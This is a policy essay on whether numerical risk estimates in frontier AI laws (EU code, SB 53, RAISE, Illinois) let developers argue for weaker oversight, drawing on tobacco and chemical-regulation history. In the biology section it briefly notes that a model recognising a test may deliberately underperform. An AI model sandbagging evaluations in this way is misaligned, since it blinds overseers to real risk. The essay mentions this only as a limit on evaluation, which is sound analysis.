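# Can quantitative risk assessment help AI developers argue for weaker oversight?

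## How a risk estimate enters a safety rule

Quantitative risk assessment means estimating in numbers how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Engineers and officials have long applied it to reactors, aircraft, chemicals and banks. Governments and researchers now ask for something similar from frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, because those models might help someone make a biological weapon or run a destructive cyberattack.

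A developer can use a risk estimate to find and fix weak safeguards. It can also use the estimate to argue to a regulator that a proposed requirement is unnecessary, too expensive for the good it does, or already met. The scope for such arguments depends a good deal on where the law uses the estimate and who calculates it.

### What the terms mean

In safety engineering, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. General management standards define risk more broadly, as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, good or bad. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) compare the two definitions in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* and prefer the safety engineering one for AI. The EU's AI Act also uses that definition.

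The paper also sets out the usual order of work. An organisation first plans, which includes setting criteria for how much risk it will accept. It then identifies what could go wrong, analyses likelihood and consequences, evaluates the result against its criteria, and reduces the risk until it is acceptable. A firm that controls both the planning and the analysis can be lenient with itself both in setting the criteria and in estimating the risk.

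A risk threshold is the level of likelihood and severity above which a risk is unacceptable, such as a maximum number of expected deaths per year. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, that triggers specified safeguards. Developers use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk because testing what a model can do is far easier than estimating how many people will try to misuse it. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies typically compare test results with capability thresholds without estimating the actual risk.

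Residual risk is what remains after a developer applies its safeguards. Absolute risk is the total risk that a system or industry poses, without comparison to any alternative. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline, such as a world with textbooks and search engines or one in which rivals already sell similar models.

Cost-benefit analysis compares the costs and benefits of a rule or decision, usually in money. For a safety rule, it needs a risk estimate because the rule's value depends on how much harm would happen without it.

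### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that attackers attempt ten mass-casualty attacks a year, that 0.1% of attempts succeed, and that each success kills 10,000 people. Expected deaths are 10 × 0.001 × 10,000, or 100 a year. A new AI model raises the chance of success to 0.3%, which raises expected deaths to 300 a year, an increase of 200. If the developer assumes that the model raises the chance to only 0.12%, the estimated increase is 20 deaths a year.

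| Invented case | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected deaths a year | Extra deaths from the model | Average wait for one success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No model | 0.1% | 100 | n/a | 100 years |
| Model, higher assumption | 0.3% | 300 | 200 | 33 years |
| Model, lower assumption | 0.12% | 120 | 20 | 83 years |

If the law set a limit of 100 extra expected deaths a year, the model would fail under the higher assumption and pass under the lower one, even though the rest of the calculation is the same.

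A developer could arrive at 0.12% without cheating. Perhaps 0.3% is right for the model without safeguards, and the developer believes that its safeguards block 90% of the added help. That leaves 10% of the 0.2-point increase, for a total risk of 0.12%. If the safeguards block less than half, the model is over the limit. Much of the argument about compliance would then be about the blocking rate, which depends on how hard real attackers try and how well the testers imitate them.

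The choice of baseline can also let a model pass. The figure of 200 comes from comparing the new model with a world without such a model. If a rival already sells one that raises the chance of success to 0.28%, the new model adds only 0.02 percentage points, or 20 deaths a year, and passes, even though expected deaths with it on the market are still 300.

Backtesting, which means checking past risk estimates against what later happened, would not help much soon because there would be very little to check. The chance of ten years without a successful attack is about 74% under the higher assumption and 89% under the lower. A regulator who saw no successful attack in ten years would therefore learn almost nothing about which assumption was right.

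### Three uses of a number

An agency deciding whether to make a rule at all can use the estimate to work out the rule's benefits. In the invented example, a rule that prevented every added death would save ten times as many lives under the higher assumption as under the lower, so it could easily pass a cost-benefit test under only the higher one. The government normally does this calculation, though it may not be well placed to. Coglianese, a legal scholar, and Crum, a computer scientist, point out in their 2025 article *Leashes, not guardrails* that regulators can know much less about the technology than AI developers do. They still regard risk analysis and cost-benefit analysis as suitable tools for deciding which uses of AI need regulation. They add that analysts should compare an AI tool's mistakes with those of existing human-run systems.

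Once a rule exists, a firm may use a number to show that it complies. The firm normally produces that number itself, since it has the test results and the staff. A regulated firm's own calculation is called an internal model when it sets or meets a legal requirement ("model" here means a set of equations, not an AI system). A familiar example is a bank's calculation of how much capital the rules require it to hold.

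Legislators can also use a number to limit when a government may intervene. A statute might, for example, let officials halt a model only if it would cause more than a stated amount of harm. Because the government is the party that wants to act, it usually has to produce the estimate for a particular model, and officials will have to rely largely on the developer's data.

The burden of proof matters here because it determines who must supply the evidence and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. With the earlier limit of 100 extra deaths, honest experts might be able to say only that the true figure is between 20 and 200. A developer that must prove its model is under the limit would then lose. If an agency must instead prove that the model is over the limit, the agency would lose on the same evidence and the model would stay on sale.

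### The firm writes the plan and the state checks it

Frontier AI law so far is mostly about compliance and mostly follows a pattern that Coglianese and Crum call management-based regulation. The firm writes its own plan for finding and monitoring risks, puts protective procedures in place, and documents what it changes. Officials or outside auditors may then inspect the plan. A prescriptive rule would instead require the firm to install particular equipment or keep pollution below a set limit. Governments have used management-based regulation for food safety, toxic pollution and chemical plant security, where sites differ too much for one detailed rule to fit them all. Coglianese and Crum think the approach suits AI well because models vary widely and change fast.

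They cite research that found less toxic air pollution in US states with pollution-planning laws, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food producers had to adopt hazard plans. This is decent evidence that a firm's own plan can reduce harm, but it only partly applies to frontier AI. Officials can check whether pollution and food safety plans are working by counting emissions and cases of food poisoning every year. A catastrophe that might come once in 33 years or once in 83 is too rare to check this way, so the regulator ends up judging the plan and the estimate instead of the outcome.

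The EU's version is a code of practice, a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI models to comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, applies to the most advanced models. The developer writes a safety framework, its own policy for assessing and reducing severe risks, and estimates the probability and severity of each one. The estimate can be a label such as "moderate" or use a grid of percentage ranges against euros of damage. The developer also decides which risks are acceptable, chiefly by defining tiers of model capability, and must leave a safety margin for problems such as tests that fail to show everything a model can do. Before releasing a model, it sends a justification to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models.

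CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that developers choose how much risk to accept but must choose in advance, so they cannot relax their standards just before a release. This is only partly right, because a developer may still change the limit by revising its framework, as long as it records how and why and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days after confirming it.

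Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessments after recent safety incidents. Uuk reports this in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), along with an open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers. The signatories object that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including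 evaluation results. Staffing is part of the problem. When the Commission published the code, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety section wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), such a developer must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework describes, among other things, the developer's own thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which the law defines partly by 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new frontier model and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of such models. None of these duties requires it to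 state a probability. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, so an estimate that turns out to be badly wrong is not in itself a violation.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends this division of labour. Companies hold much of the expertise, so they design the risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies verify their claims. The report treats SB 53 largely as a way to generate evidence for later policy and concedes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

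New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, is close to that of California's law, except that developers must describe their practices "in detail". As in California, developers set their own thresholds. Registration is already open, and on 17 November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Under a separate bill in the New York State Senate, developers would no longer set the standards alone, because a state office would set minimum standards for their frameworks by July 2028 to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk".

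Illinois borrowed much of SB 315 from California and New York and added annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026. It too takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

The regimes are similar enough that one company document can serve more than one of them. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices align with both the California law and the EU code. An optimistic assumption in such a document could reach regulators in both California and the EU.

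### Three views of the danger

People who want developers to quantify risk argue that outsiders can dispute the assumptions behind a figure such as 0.12% more easily than those behind a label such as "moderate". Critics answer that the developer chooses the assumptions and holds the data, so requiring numbers makes it easier for the developer to resist oversight. Advocates of cost-benefit tests for AI rules argue that a safety rule can cost more than it saves, and that a government should have to show that it does not.

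The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it concerns facts that other industries can help establish. Did cost-benefit tests weaken safety rules where governments adopted them? Did banks understate their risks once their own models determined how much capital they had to hold? How closely did calculated accident rates in nuclear power and aviation match the actual rates? And how often have outside reviewers confirmed an AI developer's risk findings?

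## The case for requiring developers to put numbers on risk

Supporters of mandatory numbers argue first that a threshold stated only in words commits a developer to little. Under Anthropic's policy of April 2026, a model crosses the upper threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it can "significantly help" expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. That same month, the company wrote in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.7 that, on a literal reading, many models already gave such help. It added that this reading missed the risks the policy was about, and that it would probably change the wording. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) reports the episode in a comparison of developers' policies. Anthropic was open about the problem and may have been right about the risk, but no outsider could have shown that it was wrong, because the threshold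 didn't specify how much help is significant.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a firmer commitment, under which the chance that cybercriminals use a model to cause X dollars of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Outsiders could dispute the developer's estimate of the rise, but they would still know what the developer had promised.

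Numbers also make it easier to learn from mistakes. If a developer predicts a tenfold rise in annual cyber damage and the damage stays flat, reviewers know that something in the calculation was wrong and can look for it. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is harder to check because it fits almost any outcome. Murray, Barrett and colleagues make this argument in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), and it is a good one for harms that happen often enough to count.

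A common unit would also let outsiders compare firms. Anterola and colleagues describe two models released in April 2026 and tested on the same simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI classified its model as "High" risk under its own policy and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the stronger result triggered nothing under it. The Future of Life Institute also called for quantitative thresholds in summer 2026.

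### From a limit on risk to a limit on capability

A limit on risk is of little use unless someone can tell whether a model exceeds it. Koessler and colleagues concede that nobody can yet do this reliably for frontier AI. Past incidents are few, and the relevant knowledge is split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack and what is vulnerable. Because capabilities are easier to test, Koessler and colleagues advise developers to set a risk threshold first, use it to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those when deciding whether to release a model.

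In the invented example from the previous section, a limit of 100 extra deaths a year means that a model may raise the chance of a successful attack by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.2%. The developer would ask experts which test result would indicate that a model could raise the chance that much. That result becomes the capability threshold, and a model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards. The developer still has to guess about attackers, but does so once, in advance and in writing.

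A risk limit fixed in advance is harder to relax once a model is finished, but Koessler and colleagues admit that developers are then tempted to understate the risk instead. They suggest that regulators verify the estimates, or that companies ask different assessors to estimate different steps of an attack, so that no assessor controls the total.

Estimating risks in a shared unit such as expected deaths would also show whether a developer tolerates far more risk from, say, cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Koessler and colleagues point out that the estimates would reveal this even without a limit on risk. A limit adds an obligation to act on the estimate. It also leaves the developer free to find the cheapest safeguard that works, which is useful while the technology changes too fast for regulators to prescribe one.

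Someone still has to choose the limit, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to do so. Other industries offer little guidance. In one survey Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. How strict a limit is also depends on which risks it covers. US regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. If an AI law set a limit per type of risk and let developers define the types, a developer could stay under the limit by dividing the same risk into more types.

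Until risk estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions, not determine them. Under their proposal, a company could keep a capability threshold that its own risk estimate suggests is too lax, if it had good reason to distrust the estimate. That is sensible given how poor the estimates are, but it asks much less of developers than a binding numerical limit would.

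### Building the estimate

Murray and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, offer the most detailed method for making the estimate itself. The method has six steps, and they developed it using cyberattacks as the example.

The first step is to choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and method gave 560 possibilities, which the team narrowed by asking which were plausible, which had happened before and where AI would help most. The second step is to break each scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. An attempt usually has to pass through several stages, and its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so small improvements compound. If an attack has three stages and each works half the time, the whole attack works 12.5% of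 the time. If AI raises the chance at each stage to 60%, the attack works 21.6% of the time, an increase of nearly three-quarters.

Third, the team estimates all four quantities for a world with little or no AI, using incident reports and other records. Fourth, they choose a measure of what a model can do, normally its score on a public test. The fifth step, which requires the most judgement, links that measure to the four quantities. Experts look at a test task and assume it is the hardest one a model can complete more than nine times in ten. They then estimate, for instance, the chance that a criminal group with that model could write a certain kind of malware. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence, first alone and again after a group discussion.

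In the last step, a computer draws a value for each quantity from the ranges the experts gave, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. The resulting spread of possible totals supports claims such as "a 20% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year" (these figures are invented).

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Four security experts helped to choose the scenarios, and one expert checked each baseline. The panel was small partly because the full procedure can take experts up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario. Murray and colleagues also tried using language models in place of human experts. The language models' answers closely matched those of one of two human groups, but on one scenario they gave much lower estimates than the humans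 did of how much a model with top scores on a hacking test would help attackers. A developer that could choose between the human and language model panels could pick whichever gave the result it preferred.

One experiment supports the claim that reviewers can catch errors in explicit numbers. Researchers asked a security expert to review twelve probabilities, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. But the experiment tested only one person, and it provides little evidence about whether a reviewer would notice a subtle bias in all twelve.

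A regulator who received such an estimate from a developer would want to know about three of the method's known weaknesses, which make the estimate too low. Murray and colleagues say the method probably understates total risk where a few extreme events cause most of the damage. It also assumes that the number of attackers stays the same when attacks become more likely to succeed, though success would probably attract more of them. And if the tests miss some of what a model can do, the estimate for every scenario that relies on those tests will be too low.

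The method can be tested on cyberattacks in a way that it can't be on a once-in-a-century catastrophe. One of the team's scenarios predicts that once models master a particular test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the number of ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise by enough for security firms to notice. Attributing the increase to AI would be hard, because models and attacks are both changing quickly, but researchers could still compare the prediction with what happened.

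*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the methods of nuclear and aerospace engineers but trades depth for breadth. Engineers can estimate how often a power grid will fail by combining the failure rates of its parts. A neural network has no such parts, so assessors work through a long catalogue of a system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to the outside world and the areas of life it could affect. They imagine each entry at its maximum plausible level, hold everything else fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They trace each harm step by step, both forwards from the system and backwards from the damage.

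The assessors then choose a band for severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a band for likelihood. They write down their evidence and assumptions, and if they disagree, they discuss their reasons and lean towards the highest reasonable estimate. With so little data, exact figures would overstate how much the assessors know. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) likewise accept in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that precise numbers are not always feasible or appropriate. But a broad band can be useless for enforcing a limit. In the invented example, chances of success of 0.12% and 0.3% are on opposite sides of the limit, but both would fall in a band from 0.1% to 1%.

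AI risk modeling is a young field. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, identifies only a few publications as the field's foundation, including those by Murray and Barrett. A law that required developers to quantify risk today would make them rely on methods that few people have used.

### What the method gives for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues used the approach to see whether one limit could cover several developers. They began with an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided the total among ten kinds of attack and estimated how much a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add to each.

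For ransomware against large companies, for example, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI. Half succeed, costing $4 million each, or $100 billion in all. They assume AI adds 10% more attempts and that 60% of these succeed, the rate Mythos Preview achieved on the simulated network. The extra damage is then 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion. Across all ten kinds of attack, they estimate $67.9 billion a year in extra damage if anyone can use the model online, and very different totals for other forms of release.

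| Who can use the model | Extra damage a year if cybercrime costs $100 billion | If it costs $500 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone, with a copy they can alter | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through an online service | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with extra safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
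| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

The authors compare these totals with the $1 billion figure in California's SB 53 and conclude that public access exceeds that threshold whichever baseline is right. To bring the total below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public service gives them. The authors acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because California's figure refers to a single incident and theirs adds up a year of mostly small crimes.

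The totals are much weaker evidence than they look. The authors chose the inputs for each kind of attack themselves and describe them as illustrations. They also chose the figures for how well each form of release keeps attackers out, and they cite no source. They leave out the help AI gives defenders, which makes the totals too high. But they also count AI's effect only on the added attempts, which makes the totals too low. If the existing 50,000 ransomware attempts also succeeded 60% of the time, the ransomware figure would rise from $12 billion to $32 billion.

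A more serious problem is that the total barely depends on the test result. Nearly three-quarters of it comes from phishing, email fraud, common malware and ransomware against small firms. The authors calculate that a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year. Both Mythos Preview and the weaker model would therefore exceed a limit of $1 billion, so the limit would not show which of them needed more safeguards.

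Anyone can find these problems in an afternoon because the authors published every input. If a developer had only called the risk "moderate", critics would have had nothing to recalculate. This is probably the best argument for numbers in the exercise, but it holds only if the inputs are published. A total of $67.9 billion without its inputs would be harder to question than a label, because it looks more precise.

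Anterola and colleagues would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated attack with a fixed computing budget and a number of attempts agreed in advance. This rule does not depend on their dollar figures. No model from before 2026 had completed the attack under those conditions. To avoid reacting to a fluke, they would act only when the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. But with their formula, a single success puts it above zero, so the precaution does nothing. A regulator would need to pick a minimum rate, such as 5%, or require several successes.

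So they would put a test score in the rule. For AI that speeds up AI research, they again avoid estimating harm and propose a limit on the pace of progress, set at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. They put Mythos Preview at about 2.7 times that trend. Outsiders can check limits like these far more easily than an estimate of damage, although a test score is less informative about the harm people care about.

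### Why biology gets no limit

The same authors found too little evidence to set any numerical limit for biological weapons. Investigators have records of many thousands of cyberattacks, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that the number of attempts, the chance of success and the number of deaths are all guesses. Interviewing more experts would make the guesses better informed, but there would still be no outcomes to check them against.

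The tests are a problem too. Models now do so well on written questions about planning an attack that the scores no longer distinguish between them. Practical stages, such as obtaining materials and producing a usable weapon, are the main obstacle for attackers today, and no widely accepted test covers them all. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest. Participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on laboratory plans as those without it, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful. But the samples were small, the results came without confidence intervals, and a model that recognises a test may deliberately underperform, so the trials can't establish whether the risk was rising or falling.

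Anterola and colleagues say they would change their minds if a broad panel of experts estimated that AI had at least doubled the chance of a successful attack, with most of the increase at the practical stages. They also warn that laboratory automation and AI design tools are already weakening the practical barriers.

This is a problem for the case for numbers, since biological attack is one of the catastrophes that people fear most from AI. Koessler and colleagues would reply that a developer who releases a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it writes that down. That is true, and it supports making developers publish their reasoning and the range of expert opinion, but not treating a low estimate as decisive.

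### Harms that nobody has listed

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Dark Speculation* (2025) that analysts who cannot list the possible catastrophes cannot say how likely a catastrophe is, because they cannot assign probabilities to harms they have not identified, and a total has to include those harms. Better data on known attacks would not remove this objection. A regulator reviewing a new drug may not know how often it damages the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is and how to detect it. With frontier AI, many of the possible harms have not happened and nobody has thought of them. Analysts also tend to infer future risks only from past ones.

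In practice, this makes the estimate unstable. Suppose a developer lists five routes to disaster and puts their combined chance at 0.5% a year, against a limit of 1%. Someone then thinks of a sixth route with a chance of 0.7%. The total rises to about 1.2%, which puts the model over the limit, although the model itself has not changed.

The methods above also have this problem. Murray and colleagues' formula includes a term for routes that the analyst has missed, but they set it to zero for simplicity. They also admit that their scenarios favour familiar attacks. They defend this choice by arguing that new kinds will probably account for little of the risk over the next twelve months. That assumption may be reasonable for ransomware, but it is much riskier for a model with new abilities. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that a complete list is impossible and try to sample the possibilities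 widely.

Carpenter and colleagues propose a permanent institution to search for new scenarios. One group would write detailed accounts of catastrophes that have never happened, describing how they might unfold and what might limit the damage. Insurance underwriters, working independently, would then estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the process would repeat. Keeping the groups separate should help, since people who invent a vivid disaster may overrate its chances. Underwriters could also calm exaggerated fears by assigning a very low probability to a scenario that requires many unlikely steps.

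Carpenter and colleagues cite a US terrorism insurance programme as a precedent. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The exercise shows that firms can estimate the cost of a disaster nobody has seen. But in the part that Carpenter and colleagues quote, insurers had to estimate only their losses, not the likelihood of the bomb, and likelihood is the harder half of the problem for AI.

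The proposal is a partial answer. Carpenter and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that, under certain assumptions, their process gives better estimates than relying on past events alone, though that is a low standard. They accept that it cannot eliminate the uncertainty. Each round adds scenarios to the list without showing how many are still missing, although a regulator might reasonably worry if new teams kept finding serious scenarios that earlier teams had overlooked.

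The objection also applies to risk described in words. A developer that calls its risk "low" has left out the same unimagined harms, and the omission is harder to see than in a numerical estimate. A regulator can reduce the problem by setting limits for particular harms, such as deaths from biological attacks, so that analysts need to list only the ways that harm could happen.

If the estimates for the listed routes to harm are sound and add up to more than the risk limit, the model is over the limit, because further routes could only add to the total. If they add up to less, the model may still be over the limit because of routes that nobody has listed. Even a good list therefore cannot show that the total is below the limit, which a developer has to show if it wants permission to do without a safeguard.

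## The case that risk numbers favour the regulated firm

Critics of quantitative regulation argue that the gaps and guesses in a risk estimate tend to help the firm. Their best-known book is *Priceless* (2004), by the economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling. Heinzerling and Ackerman's shorter *Pricing the Priceless* (2002) had already concluded that cost-benefit analysis "repeatedly leads to biased and misleading results". Two American legal scholars, Wagner and Thomas McGarity, reached related conclusions by studying the regulation of toxic chemicals. Wagner's *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995) draws on McGarity's work. Together, the critics describe five ways risk estimates can favour the firm, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

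### Harms without a number count as zero

If analysts can't put a price on a benefit, they leave it out of the cost-benefit test, which has the same effect as valuing it at zero. Costs are easier to estimate, because a firm can usually say what new equipment or an extra month of testing would cost.

Suppose an AI safety rule costs developers $300 million a year. It prevents $200 million of cybercrime a year and also makes a biological attack less likely, by an amount nobody can estimate. If the analyst leaves out the biological benefit, the rule appears to lose $100 million a year. But the analyst has shown only that the rule is worth having if that benefit exceeds $100 million a year. If the government values a prevented death at $10 million, the rule would break even by preventing ten expected deaths a year. With the ten attempted attacks a year in the earlier example, each able to kill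 10,000 people, the rule would only have to lower each attempt's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points.

*The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* (Sinden, 2019) points out that scholars have argued about the theory of this problem for decades but largely ignored how often it occurs. Some evidence comes from the EU. *Working the System* (Smith, Fooks and colleagues, 2010) cites a review of 137 impact assessments that the European Commission carried out in 2005 and 2006. An impact assessment sets out the likely effects of a proposed law, often in the style of a cost-benefit analysis. More than half of those reviewed did not contain the word "health". This suggests the problem may be common, though some of the proposals may have had little to do with health.

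### The regulator has to prove the harm

A law that forbids new rules without a risk assessment puts the burden of proof on officials, even if its text never mentions that burden. US courts placed similar burdens on agencies in cases about benzene and asbestos.

The main rival approach in Europe is the precautionary principle. It lets officials act against a severe or irreversible harm when they have reasonable grounds to expect it, even without scientific consensus. *Corporate coalitions and policy making in the European Union* (Smith, Fooks and colleagues, 2015) cites the risk scholar Ragnar Löfstedt, according to whom the EU moved away from that principle when it introduced its impact assessment guidelines. Policymakers then had to show that a product did enough harm to justify intervention.

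Legislators can reverse this mechanism by writing the law differently. The EU intended its chemicals law, REACH, to make companies supply the data behind their safety claims, including for chemicals already on sale. A missing number would then count against the company.

### Firms hold the data and can pay for more analysis

The fight over REACH also shows how much analysis an industry can buy. After the Commission opened a consultation on the draft in May 2003, the chemical industry hired consultants to estimate what the law would cost. Smith and colleagues report that these studies greatly exaggerated the costs, and that they influenced policymakers even though the exaggeration was known.

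The Commission lacked the resources to do the assessment itself, and it had trouble finding an independent firm because the industry had hired so many of those able to do the work. One of its departments chose Arthur D. Little, a consultancy already working on an assessment for the German chemical industry. The consultancy used the same parameters and methods for both clients. Its estimate of the cost to industry was 300 to 600 times the Commission's most conservative figure.

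The disputed numbers there were costs. AI developers, like banks that calculate their own capital requirements, have the same advantage over the risk figures.

### Demands for analysis cause delay

In the 1970s, Congress told US agencies to limit toxic chemicals to levels that scientists considered safe. Wagner calculates that by 1987 the agencies had issued less than 15% of the necessary standards. In two decades, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set standards for seven hazardous air pollutants, out of at least 189 that Congress eventually listed. The average time per substance ranged from 20 months to six years. One study estimated that going ten years without a tighter benzene standard caused between 30 and 490 leukaemia deaths.

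A court settlement led the EPA to base its standards for toxic water pollution on what the best available equipment could achieve, rather than on what level was safe. The agency went from issuing about two standards a year to seven or eight. Within ten years it had issued rules for 26 of 28 industry groups, covering all 126 toxic substances on its list.

This comparison is the best evidence for the delay mechanism, but it doesn't isolate that mechanism, because Congress also named the pollutants, which saved the EPA from having to choose them. Naming contaminants doesn't guarantee prompt standards, though. In 1986, Congress listed 83 drinking water contaminants and set tight deadlines, but two years after the last deadline the EPA still had no standards for 40% of them.

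Some of the delay also comes from hearings, reviews and lawsuits, which slow every kind of rule, whether or not it depends on science. McGarity found that the US workplace safety agency took six months to produce a standard in 1972 and more than five years in the 1990s. But the Federal Trade Commission also took more than five years, and its industry-wide rules need no scientific findings.

A standard based on the best equipment may leave people exposed to dangerous levels or make firms pay for protection that nobody needs. Speed may still matter more for AI, because several generations of newer models would come and go before a five-year assessment of one model was finished.

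### Value choices hide in technical assumptions

Wagner illustrates this mechanism with formaldehyde in drinking water. Suppose the EPA wants to know what concentration would give one person in a million cancer. Scientists can give animals high doses and count tumours. Someone must then decide whether benign tumours count, which curve to use to estimate the effect of low doses, and how much more sensitive people are than the animals. Regulators often assume that people are 100 times as sensitive.

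Experiments can't settle most of these questions. McGarity calculated that researchers would have to feed a dose to three million animals, and compare them with three million others, to show with 95% confidence that it gives cancer to fewer than one animal in a million. The physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-science" for such questions, which people can ask of science but can't use it to answer.

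Estimates of the risk from the same exposure to the sweetener saccharin ranged from one death per billion people to 1,200 cancer cases per million, depending on the curve used to relate dose to risk. Someone who picks a cautious curve has decided how much risk other people should bear, but the published standard may describe that choice as scientific judgement.

The same arithmetic limits what tests of AI safeguards can show. If testers try 300 times to get round a safeguard and always fail, they can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one attempt in 100 would succeed. Even this estimate holds only if real attackers resemble the testers. A developer has to add assumptions to claim anything stronger.

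Ackerman and Heinzerling make a similar complaint about cost-benefit analysts, who put a price on a life and then discount future benefits, as if a life saved later were worth less. At a discount rate of 3% a year, preventing 100 deaths in 30 years' time counts the same as preventing 41 today. At 7%, the equivalent is 13. The choice of rate could therefore decide whether a rule against a slow-acting poison passes a cost-benefit test.

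Wagner, however, accuses government agencies, not firms. She argues that officials present policy choices as science, sometimes without realising it, because this protects them from politicians, courts and the public. Industry can use this argument too, because an agency's hidden assumptions can make a rule too strict as well as too lax. In *The Reverse Science Charade*, Conrad (2003), who was counsel for the American Chemistry Council, a trade body, called her article one of the decade's most significant on environmental regulation. Presenting policy choices as science therefore helps whoever makes the estimate, which under current AI laws is mostly the developer.

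### What British American Tobacco hoped to gain

The critics' best documentary evidence concerns British American Tobacco (BAT). Lawsuits in the United States forced tobacco companies to release many of their internal papers. Between April and September 2008, Smith and colleagues searched an archive of these papers, reviewed just under 6,800 documents and identified 714 that dealt with BAT's efforts to change how the EU makes rules. They also interviewed officials, lobbyists and health campaigners. Their account mainly covers 1995 to 2001, and the archive holds far fewer papers from 2000 onwards.

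In 1995, BAT was worried about bans on smoking in public places. Its managers had watched the American company Philip Morris campaign to redefine risk assessment so it could be used to challenge the EPA's classification of second-hand smoke as a human carcinogen, and they wanted something similar in Europe. According to Smith and colleagues, BAT planned to promote rules for judging epidemiological studies under which the risk from second-hand smoke would not count as unacceptable.

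The consultancy Charles Barker advised BAT to work through a front organisation and recruit other industries, such as chemicals and pharmaceuticals. It also warned that environmental campaigners might take over the guidelines and that a proper assessment might confirm that second-hand smoke was dangerous. BAT went ahead, apparently confident that it could influence the method. Neither the company nor its advisers seem to have believed that risk numbers automatically favour industry.

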